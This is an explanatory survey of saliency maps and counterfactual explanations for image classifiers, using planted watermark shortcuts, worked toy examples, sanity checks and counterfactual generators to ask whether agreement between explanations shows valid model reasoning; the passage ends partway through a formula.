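# Agreement between counterfactual and saliency explanations as evidence of valid model reasoning

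## The inference from matching explanations to valid reasoning

Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are two ways of finding out what a neural network's output depends on. A saliency map scores how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, mattered to one output. Researchers usually draw the scores over the photograph in colour, as a heatmap. A counterfactual explanation is a realistic, slightly changed version of the photograph for which the network gives a different output. When both point to the same feature, and a person would have used that feature too, the network may be solving its task in the way its designers meant. Reaching that conclusion takes more than one step, and the steps need different kinds of support.

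### What a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its developers attach the correct label to each image in a collection, then run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The labels are the only instruction the network receives, and the label "smiling" doesn't specify that the mouth is the reason for it. The network can therefore also reduce its training error by using any other feature that happens to go with smiling in the collection.

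A feature of this kind is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as rules that hold within the training data and fail in the real world. Reliance on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was picking up unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, list some well-known cases: a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag, one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers. They connect these cases with simplicity bias. When several features predict the label, networks tend to learn one that is easy to fit, and a watermark is easier to fit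 than the shape of a mouth.

High test accuracy does not rule any of this out. Developers measure accuracy on images that the network did not train on, but those images usually come from the same collection as the training images. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients and marks its X-rays in its own way, the marks also appear in the test images, and a network that relies on them will still do well on the test. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before, which suggests that those classifiers had not learned to detect the disease in the lungs.

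### The smile classifier

In one experiment, Delzer and Bender used a planted shortcut, one that experimenters put into the training data themselves, so they knew beforehand what a network could exploit. They trained a network to distinguish smiling faces from others using pictures from CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They added a watermark to the lower right corner of every picture and varied its opacity. The watermark was strong in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others, so only 16 of the 800 training pictures broke the pattern.

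The network correctly labeled 94.0% of 200 further pictures with the same pattern. Delzer and Bender chose the final version of the network by its accuracy on those pictures, as developers commonly do, so nothing in the selection worked against the shortcut. They then tested it on 19,400 faces among which strong and faint watermarks were equally common on smiling and unsmiling people. Accuracy fell to 51.3%, roughly what guessing would give, and was 7.3% in the worst of the four combinations of smile and watermark. The network behaved much like a rule that ignores the face and calls every strongly watermarked picture a smile, which would score 98% on the biased pictures and 50% on the balanced ones.

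The explanations are consistent with this. Delzer and Bender made heatmaps with a method that traces the output back through the network to the pixels, and these highlight the watermark. On some smiling faces, they barely highlight the mouth. On one unsmiling face, the heatmap shows the mouth counting towards "not smiling" and a bold watermark counting against it.

Delzer and Bender also show two counterfactual explanations, made with an image-generating model, that each change the network's output from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one, the mouth has changed and the person now smiles. In the other, the mouth is the same and only the watermark has become stronger. They call the first a "true" counterfactual and the second a "false" one. These terms can mislead, because the stronger watermark did change the output, so the second explanation is accurate about the network. Only its new label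 is false, since the person in the picture is still visibly not smiling.

People want both kinds of explanation because they answer different questions. As *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* points out, a saliency map shows where the influential regions of an image are, and a counterfactual explanation shows the minimal change that would reverse the decision. In an example from *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, a network judged whether faces were young. The heatmaps marked the top of a woman's head and the area around a man's eyes and one ear, but they didn't show why those places mattered or what change to them would have altered the label. The same problem arises with the smile classifier. Every picture contains a watermark, and an observer can't tell which property of it matters from a highlighted corner, but can from the counterfactual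 with the stronger watermark.

### The three steps

Written out, the inference from agreement to valid reasoning looks like this:

1. The saliency map and the counterfactual explanation identify the same feature.
2. So the network relies on that feature.
3. The feature is the intended one and no shortcut contributes to the output, so the network's reasoning is valid.

"Valid" means only that the network follows the intended strategy, solving the task with the features its designers meant it to use. Step 1 is about the two explanations, and anyone can check it by comparing them. Step 2 is about the network, and step 3 also involves the task.

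The move from step 1 to step 2 fails if both explanations share a fault. An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, shows that explanation methods can share one. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group trained on pictures with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second on pictures with a watermark on half of each, and the third on pictures without watermarks. Only the first group could learn to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and those networks did noticeably worse once the association was removed. Yet five saliency methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average patch of the picture for all the networks, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark was associated with dogs or appeared equally on both animals in training explained at most 3%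 of the variation in that score.

The five methods agreed on the watermark, but their agreement was almost no evidence of whether the network had learned to exploit it. Clark and colleagues did not test counterfactual explanations, so their result does not show that counterfactuals would fail in the same way. It does weaken the usual interpretation of the heatmap that Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019, which highlighted a copyright tag on horse pictures and became a standard example of a saliency map exposing a shortcut. The tag correlated with horses in that collection, but the heatmap alone could not establish that the network used that correlation.

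Step 2 has better support in the case of the smile classifier. The output flipped when only the watermark visibly changed, and accuracy fell sharply when the watermark and smile no longer occurred together. Without these two results, the highlighted corner in the saliency map would justify little more than suspicion.

Schuster and Boge (2025) address the same gap from the philosophy of science in *How can we trust opaque systems?* They hold that consistent results from different methods with the same goal are necessary for trusting explanations of a network, but not sufficient, since all the methods may agree and still be wrong. There is usually no ground truth, meaning an independent record of what the network did, to check an explanation against. Their concern is whether the explanations are right about the network, and even if they are, step 3 still has to be made.

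### What no explanation supplies

The heatmap is bright over the watermark, and the counterfactual changes only the watermark. The two explanations agree, and the network does rely on the watermark. If they had agreed on the mouth instead, the agreement would have been just as strong, but the reasoning would have been judged valid rather than invalid, solely because we know that people smile with their mouths and that watermarks have nothing to do with smiling. Neither explanation contains that knowledge. A network built to sort photographs by the agency that sold them could have a heatmap with the same bright corner, and the watermark would be the intended feature.

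With faces, everyone already has the missing premise, which is probably why it goes unnoticed. It is easier to see in another of Delzer and Bender's datasets, where the task is to tell from microscope images whether an ovarian follicle is dormant or growing. The correct criterion is the number of layers of a certain type of cell. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion. A heatmap that covers the follicle and a counterfactual in which the follicle swells would look entirely satisfactory to someone who has never studied follicles. Delzer and Bender themselves lacked the expert knowledge to judge easily, for a set of tissue images used to detect breast cancer, whether the generated counterfactuals were realistic and whether the networks had labelled them correctly.

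The dependence is explicit in one of the repair methods compared, which needs a teacher to sort the counterfactuals into true and false. The explanation method only produces the changed picture, so the teacher has to judge the change. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a second network trained on data without the bias.

Step 3 also claims that no shortcut contributes, which is harder to establish than the claim that the intended feature plays a part. Suppose an auditor of the smile classifier finds a face where the heatmap marks the mouth and the counterfactual also changes it. Step 1 holds, and step 2 may well hold, since the mouth has some influence on this network. Because the mouth is the intended feature, an auditor who took this agreement as evidence of valid reasoning would approve a classifier that gets more than nine in ten faces wrong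 in its worst group.

Delzer and Bender warn that some heatmaps will look valid even if the network relies on a shortcut, because not every image contains the misleading feature, and a person who does not know what to look for would have to inspect a great many heatmaps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every instance, even when the network exploits it consistently. There may also be shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Delzer and Bender had one misleading feature in mind for each dataset, but when they grouped heatmaps by similarity, they found two more candidates: a black bar that appeared only on images of healthy tissue and, in a task about hair colour, the colour of the background.

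### Agreement with whom?

So far "agreement" has meant method agreement, where two explanation methods identify the same features for the same network and input. In published work, the word often means that an explanation matches what a human expert expected. This second property is called plausibility. It differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what the output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language-processing systems and observes that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator that has learned from explanations written by people will produce convincing reasons for a decision, but those reasons may have had no bearing on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that researchers often measure plausibility by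 how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people have marked.

When the smile classifier relies on the watermark, a heatmap highlighting the watermark is faithful but implausible, while one highlighting only the mouth would be plausible but unfaithful. Choosing the explanation method with the more sensible-looking heatmaps would therefore favor the unfaithful one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process, so they have to measure faithfulness indirectly. The available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

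Medical imaging has many examples of the two properties being conflated. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* reports that heatmaps for 15 test cases highlighted lung tissue and nodules and avoided text on the scans. It concludes that the classifier's 98% accuracy "arises from medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations". The paper used only one explanation method, so its argument goes directly from plausibility to step 3, without any agreement between methods. It acknowledges in the same passage that the maps are too coarse to distinguish benign nodules from malignant ones.

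Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026), in *TrustNet*, have a stronger case. They compared three heatmap methods on six brain scans, and all three marked the visible damage in the strokes the network had detected. From this they infer that the damage drives the decision. Removing the highlighted pixels also lowered the network's confidence, which is evidence for step 2. On step 3, they raise the concern that a network trained on 94 patients from one hospital may have learned features of that hospital, and they think good results on a public dataset only partly answer it.

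Other studies claim only that their explanations are plausible. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* states that inspecting heatmaps cannot prove that the highlighted features caused a prediction or fully exclude shortcut learning. In *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage*, several explanation methods pointed to the wound, which the paper treats as association, not causal proof. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average but noted visible attention to artefacts in 9% of them.

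Plausible explanations can increase people's trust in a model even when they haven't been shown to reflect its reasoning. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* found strong alignment between experts and heatmaps in 74.7% of cases, and in 86.7% of the evaluations the experts reported more trust in the classifier after seeing the maps. The paper calls this evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Such trust may do the most harm when the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

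## How saliency maps are computed and where they fail

The colours of a heatmap represent different quantities depending on the method that computed them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method depends on choices, such as how to define a feature's absence, and a different choice can produce a different map for the same network and picture.

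The differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has only two inputs, m for how broadly the mouth smiles and w for how strong the watermark is, and computes this score for "smiling":

f(m, w) = 1 − ReLU(1 − m − w)

ReLU, a standard component of image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The score therefore equals m + w until that sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. A broad smile with a strong watermark, say m = 1 and w = 2, scores 1, and either feature alone would give the same score.

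### Gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each input xᵢ, it gives ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when that input alone changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and researchers often plot only its absolute value.

At m = 1 and w = 2 the score of the small network is flat, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank, even though removing both the smile and the watermark would reduce the score to 0. This failure is called saturation, and it can also occur where the function is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. A shortcut can also be strong enough to saturate the score, so a faint gradient over a watermark is poor evidence that the watermark doesn't matter.

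Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input version of this network to motivate a remedy, integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of all features, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

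In practice, implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. For the small network with a baseline of m = 0 and w = 0, the inputs at a fraction α of the way are m = α and w = 2α, which sum to 3α. The score rises only over the first third of the line. Both gradients are 1 there and 0 afterwards, so each averages 1/3. Multiplying these averages by the changes in m and w, which are 1 and 2, gives the mouth 1/3 and the watermark 2/3.

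The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the network's output for the face and for the baseline. This property, called completeness, puts the scores in the same units as the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide the total. A path that first raised m to 1 and only then raised w would also be complete, but would assign the whole total to the mouth. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from other sets of axioms, though the user still has to choose the baseline.

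### Tracing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps of the smile classifier, starts with the score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron i receives a share of the relevance R of every neuron j above it, in proportion to what it contributed to j:

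Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes on 1.5 and 0.5. The relevance in each layer adds up to the original score, a property called conservation.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same neuron would pass on 60 and −58. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the denominator or give positive contributions extra weight, often using different rules for different layers. Relevance propagation is a family of methods, and the choice of rules affects the map. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that it can produce different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical for every possible input. This is a problem for anyone using the map to learn what the output depends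 on, because the outputs of both networks depend on the inputs in exactly the same way.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier consists of channels, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a channel's grid Aᵏ to get one weight αₖ per channel. It then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

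L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

A high value at a position means that patterns which generally raise the class score are present there. Because of the averaging, those patterns may not have raised the score from that position. Suppose a channel detects its pattern equally strongly in the left and right halves of a picture, but the score has a gradient of 2 for the left half and 0 for the right. The average is 1, so the map marks both halves equally, even though the right half has no influence. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that omits the averaging to avoid this kind of error.

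### Hiding parts of the picture

Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, for example with a grey square, and records how far the score falls. In the small network, removing only the smile or only the watermark leaves the score at 1, because the remaining feature is enough to keep it there. Both features therefore get 0.

LIME covers many random combinations of patches instead. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's score from which patches were visible, giving more weight to versions close to the unaltered image. The linear model's coefficients are the saliency scores. For photographs, the patches are usually superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

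SHAP is a set of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values, which come from a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the features in the set S are present, and d the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is a sum over all sets S that do not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

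The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the set. The first is the probability that the features before i are exactly this set when features are added in random order, so the Shapley value is the average amount that i adds over all orders. The small network has two possible orders. Whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which is too many for a photograph. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of feature sets, using LIME's linear fit with a particular weighting.

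The same network and the same face have now produced these scores:

| Method | Mouth | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All of the calculations are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂), where integrated gradients assign all of the attribution to one input and Shapley values split it evenly. They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. The difference matters a lot to someone auditing the smile classifier, because the watermark's share ranges from zero to two thirds.

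A photograph of a face with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall for that reason alone. Filling the square with realistic content would help, but a second model would have to generate it.

### What the map leaves out

The choice of baseline can change a saliency map substantially. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each input. From (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated. For the smile classifier, a face with a faint watermark would be a more informative baseline than a black image.

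A black baseline also hides the influence of black pixels, because each score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for those pixels. If the bar on Delzer and Bender's healthy-tissue images is perfectly black, integrated gradients with this baseline will give it a score of zero, however heavily the network relies on it. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) mentions a related finding by Kindermans and colleagues that shifting all inputs by a constant changed the maps of some methods even though the outputs stayed identical.

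A saliency map's resolution limits which features it can distinguish. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, so each Grad-CAM score covers a 32 × 32 pixel square. A mole and a ruler mark beside it can fall into the same square. Gradient maps have a score for every pixel, but Sarpong and Commey note that gradients in deep networks can vary almost like random noise.

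Even a perfectly sharp saliency map gives each location only one score, so it can't show whether a model used an ovarian follicle's size or its number of cell layers, which involve largely the same pixels. A pixel's signed gradient shows whether brightening it would raise the model's output, but size, shape and texture depend on the arrangement of many pixels, which separate scores don't describe.

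When a cue covers the whole image, a saliency map has no particular location to highlight. Delzer and Bender list colour casts among the simple signals that networks often rely on. Suppose a network has learned that smiling faces tend to come from photographs with a reddish tint, and it scores each picture by its average redness, where a pixel's redness is its red value minus the mean of its green and blue values. The gradient is the same at every pixel, so its map is uniform. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give each pixel a score proportional to its redness. The lips are often the reddest part of a face, so the mouth would be the brightest spot on the heatmap. Most of the total attribution would come from the faint scores everywhere else, but few people would suspect a colour cast from that map.

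### Maps of networks with random weights

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputing the maps at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM.

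With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those of the original map. Plotting only the size of the scores would have hidden this change. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, attribute such similarities between maps to the multiplication by the input, which carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

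In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but performed at chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network but draws outlines that look much like an explanation.

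Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the weights do, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. A map of pure noise would score very well, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. Randomizing the upper layers also preserves some of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the layers above do. Strongly activated regions also tend to remain influential. They prove that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights.

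They also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation were better than gradients and integrated gradients at identifying regions whose blurring lowered the score, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the case against guided backpropagation, because its maps still looked the same at the last stage of the 2018 test, when no trained layer was left to preserve anything.

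*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the check with 565 photographs and three networks. The results for one of them, VGG-16, compare the maps before and after full randomisation, where 0 means no similarity and 1 means identical ranks or edges:

| Method | Rank order of scores | Edges in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
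| Relevance propagation (small constant added) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The high edge similarity for LIME and KernelSHAP comes from their superpixels, whose borders depend on the image and not the network. The same method can also pass or fail depending on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from RISE, a method that averages over many random masks, had a cosine similarity of 0.999 before and after randomisation, which suggests that nothing had changed. However, their rank correlation was −0.08, and the most important 10% of each map overlapped no more than chance would predict. Some newer methods do poorly even when judged by rank correlation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a value of about 1.00 for its own variant of relevance propagation.

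### Tests against known lesions

A saliency map can depend on a model's weights and still misrepresent them. In medical imaging, researchers often check maps against the areas that doctors have marked. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) did this for eight methods on chest X-rays. Its simple baseline was a single mask, the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation data, used for every patient. Only XRAI, a region-based form of integrated gradients, was significantly better than this mask. On a scale where 1 is perfect, XRAI scored 0.22 for collapsed lungs, against 0.14 for the mask and 0.40 for a network trained specifically to outline them. However, XRAI failed the randomisation test, which guided backpropagation passed. A method passed here if randomising the weights made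 its map less similar to the original than maps of two different X-rays are to each other.

These scores measure plausibility, so a low score can mean either that the map is wrong about the classifier or that the map is right and the classifier relied on something other than the lesion. Arun and colleagues found that two methods that smooth their maps by averaging over noisy copies of the image located pneumonia better with random network weights than with trained ones. A classifier's reliance on something other than the lesion doesn't easily explain that result.

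Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, removed most of this ambiguity by adding two small, round artificial lesions to every image in one class and none in the other. The backgrounds were either random noise or real brain scans, and the lesions were the only systematic difference between the classes. The networks correctly classified 98% of new noise images and 94% of new brain scans, so they must have been detecting the lesions, although this doesn't show exactly which pixels in and around a lesion they used.

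Gradient maps matched the lesions comparatively well on both backgrounds, brain scans and noise. Basic relevance propagation did well on the brain scans but less well on noise, even though the lesions were identical. Guided backpropagation and two other methods mostly redrew the background. On scans without lesions, the gradient and relevance propagation maps sometimes marked spots that a doctor would read as lesions. Those spots may have had some influence on the output, because the network has to process a healthy scan to classify it as healthy.

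## How counterfactual explanations are generated and where they fail

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching, and the design of the search affects which explanation it finds, much as the choice of baseline affects a saliency heatmap.

### The smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to explain an automated decision by the closest alternative input that would have led to a different decision. In the notation of Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), the search looks for

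x′ = argmin [ d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_target) ]

Here d measures how far the new picture x′ is from the original x, and d′ measures how far the network's output for x′ is from the target output. λ sets how much the second term counts. A program usually starts from x and adjusts it in small steps using the gradient of this sum, while the network's weights stay fixed.

A counterfactual explanation can depend on the choice of d, as the two-input network from the previous section shows. The network's score is m + w, the smile plus the watermark, capped at 1. Suppose it labels a face "smiling" if the score is at least 0.5. A face with m = 0.1 and w = 0.1 scores 0.2, and raising either feature to 0.4 flips the label. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, both solutions are at distance 0.3, and so is any split of the 0.3 increase between the two features. If d is the straight-line distance,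 the closest solution raises both features by 0.15. The explanation for the same face can therefore be the mouth, the watermark or both.

A counterfactual is harder to find for the face with m = 1 and w = 2. Either feature alone is enough to keep the score at 1, so the counterfactual has to change both. But both gradients are 0 at that point, so a gradient-based search has no direction to move in.

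### Adversarial examples

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose each value shifts the score by only 0.0001 per step of brightness. Changing every value by one step in the favourable direction then shifts the score by about 15, and nobody would see a difference. Minimising the objective over raw pixels tends to produce adversarial examples like this, which look almost unchanged but which the network now misclassifies.

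Freiesleben explains why the search for a counterfactual can end at an adversarial example. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and photographs of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input that the network labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output is unreliable on such inputs. Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause. Ilyas and colleagues, whom Freiesleben cites, argue that networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that people don't use. If they are right, an adversarial example may faithfully explain the network's output even though people can't understand the explanation.

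Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent and distinguish them by whether the changed quantities mean anything to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which methods for producing the two are equivalent. Freiesleben objects that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 redrawn as a 9, but no adversarial examples.

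By that definition, the unsmiling face with the strengthened watermark is also an adversarial example, because "smiling" is the wrong label for it. But an auditor can see and name what changed, which they couldn't do if each pixel had changed by one brightness step. Whether a picture can serve as an explanation depends on whether the change is visible, not on whether the new label is correct.

### Keeping the picture realistic

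To exclude invisible changes, researchers require x′ to be a realistic image. No formula describes the set of realistic images, so they have to approximate it with a second network, a generative model trained to produce such images.

The simplest version uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers z and a decoder D that redraws the picture from z. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, applied one to chest X-ray classifiers. Their method takes a single gradient and moves along it:

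z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x′_λ = D(z_λ)

Applying the gradient to z limits the results to images that the decoder D can generate, whereas applying it directly to the pixels would give an adversarial example. Varying λ produces a short video in which, for example, a heart grows or shrinks as the prediction changes. The program chooses the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%, which may not flip the label.

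A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, trained a GAN to alter maps of brain activity so that a classifier would assign them to a different one of seven tasks. The explanation is the altered map minus the original. The generator was trained to produce maps that the discriminator would classify as real and as belonging to the target task, and to convert those maps back to the originals. Only one other term in the generator's training loss involved the classifier being explained, and it had the same weight as the term for the discriminator's task classification. Some of the changes may therefore show how the tasks differ in the data, whether or not the classifier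 uses those differences.

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Adding some noise to an altered photograph and then removing it with the model produces a similar photograph with most of the unrealistic detail gone.

### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

A realistic picture can still flip the label through some local quirk of the network. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer to avoid this and to produce more than one explanation per picture. Its central step is

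z ← z − γ ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε)

In this formula, z is the current image, ε is noise, each d is one denoising step of a diffusion model, and γ is the step size. The surrogate network f̂ is a smoother copy of the classifier f.

The program first builds the surrogate by training a new network to reproduce f's outputs. The training data include blends of two pictures and adversarially altered pictures. The new network replaces ReLU with functions that have no flat parts, such as softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ). With softplus, the small network has a gradient of 0.12 for both features at m = 1 and w = 2, where ReLU gave 0. A search can now lower both features together until the smile is gone, then keep lowering the watermark until the label flips.

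At each step, the program adds noise to the picture, denoises it, applies the surrogate and passes the gradient back through all these operations. The denoising suppresses parts of the gradient that don't correspond to realistic changes. A sparsifier then keeps the change small by penalising the sum of all pixel differences and resetting regions to their original pixels. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) describes such a reset for a successor method, which blurs the map of differences between the original and changed pictures and restores the original pixels wherever the blurred value is below a threshold.

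From the second counterfactual onwards, the lock blocks changes in directions that earlier counterfactuals have already taken. Suppose a classifier responds to a man's hat, his bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie. In the second, the lock keeps the bow tie in place, and the sparsifier allows only one of the remaining changes, such as removing the hat. The search stops when the original classifier f, not the surrogate, changes its output.

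Bender and colleagues removed each component in turn and repeated the test on artificial pictures of a small square against a plain background. The task was to tell whether the square was bright, but the brightness of the square and background were correlated in the training data, and the network had learned to use the background. A flip "transfers" if the same change to the picture also flips the prediction of a copy of the classifier trained from a different random start, which suggests that the flip doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. Diversity is close to 0 if two counterfactuals for the same picture change the same thing.

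| Version | Outputs flipped (%) | Flips that transfer (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 74.8 |
| Without the surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 37.0 |
| Without the sparsifier | 100.0 | 93.6 | 6.5 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 7.4 |

Without the surrogate, the search almost never left its starting point, so the other two figures in that row are based on very few images. Diversity depended on the sparsifier as well as the lock, because if the first counterfactual changes everything at once, the second has little left to change.

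On smiling and unsmiling faces with a planted watermark, the complete method flipped the output for 94% of the pictures, and all of these flips transferred. DiME, an earlier diffusion method, flipped 88.5%, but only 12.4% of its flips transferred. The two methods would look about equally good if judged only by how often they flipped the output.

However, transfer is a limited test, because a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will transfer without altering anything meaningful. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, reran the method on a blond-hair classifier, and 96.5% of its flips transferred. In a random sample of 16 faces, many of the flips came from mask-like shapes and textures that don't belong on a face.

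### Editing the representation of a foundation model

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer is slow and needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier. Two papers from 2026 use foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, to reduce these problems. Zeid and Bender keep the surrogate, the sparsifier and a form of the lock, but search in the compressed representation of a ready-made image generator. They estimate the finished picture directly at each step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the full chain. Their method produces counterfactuals of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels.

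Bender, Kunz and colleagues drop the gradient search altogether. A foundation model converts the picture into a representation z, and a dictionary supplies directions in the space of representations that ideally correspond to single concepts, such as hair colour. The program moves z along one direction and has a diffusion model draw the result. To choose which way to move, it approximates the classifier by a linear function P(z) = w·z + b. Along direction v, the approximate score reaches the boundary after a step of

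δ* = −P(z) / (w·v)

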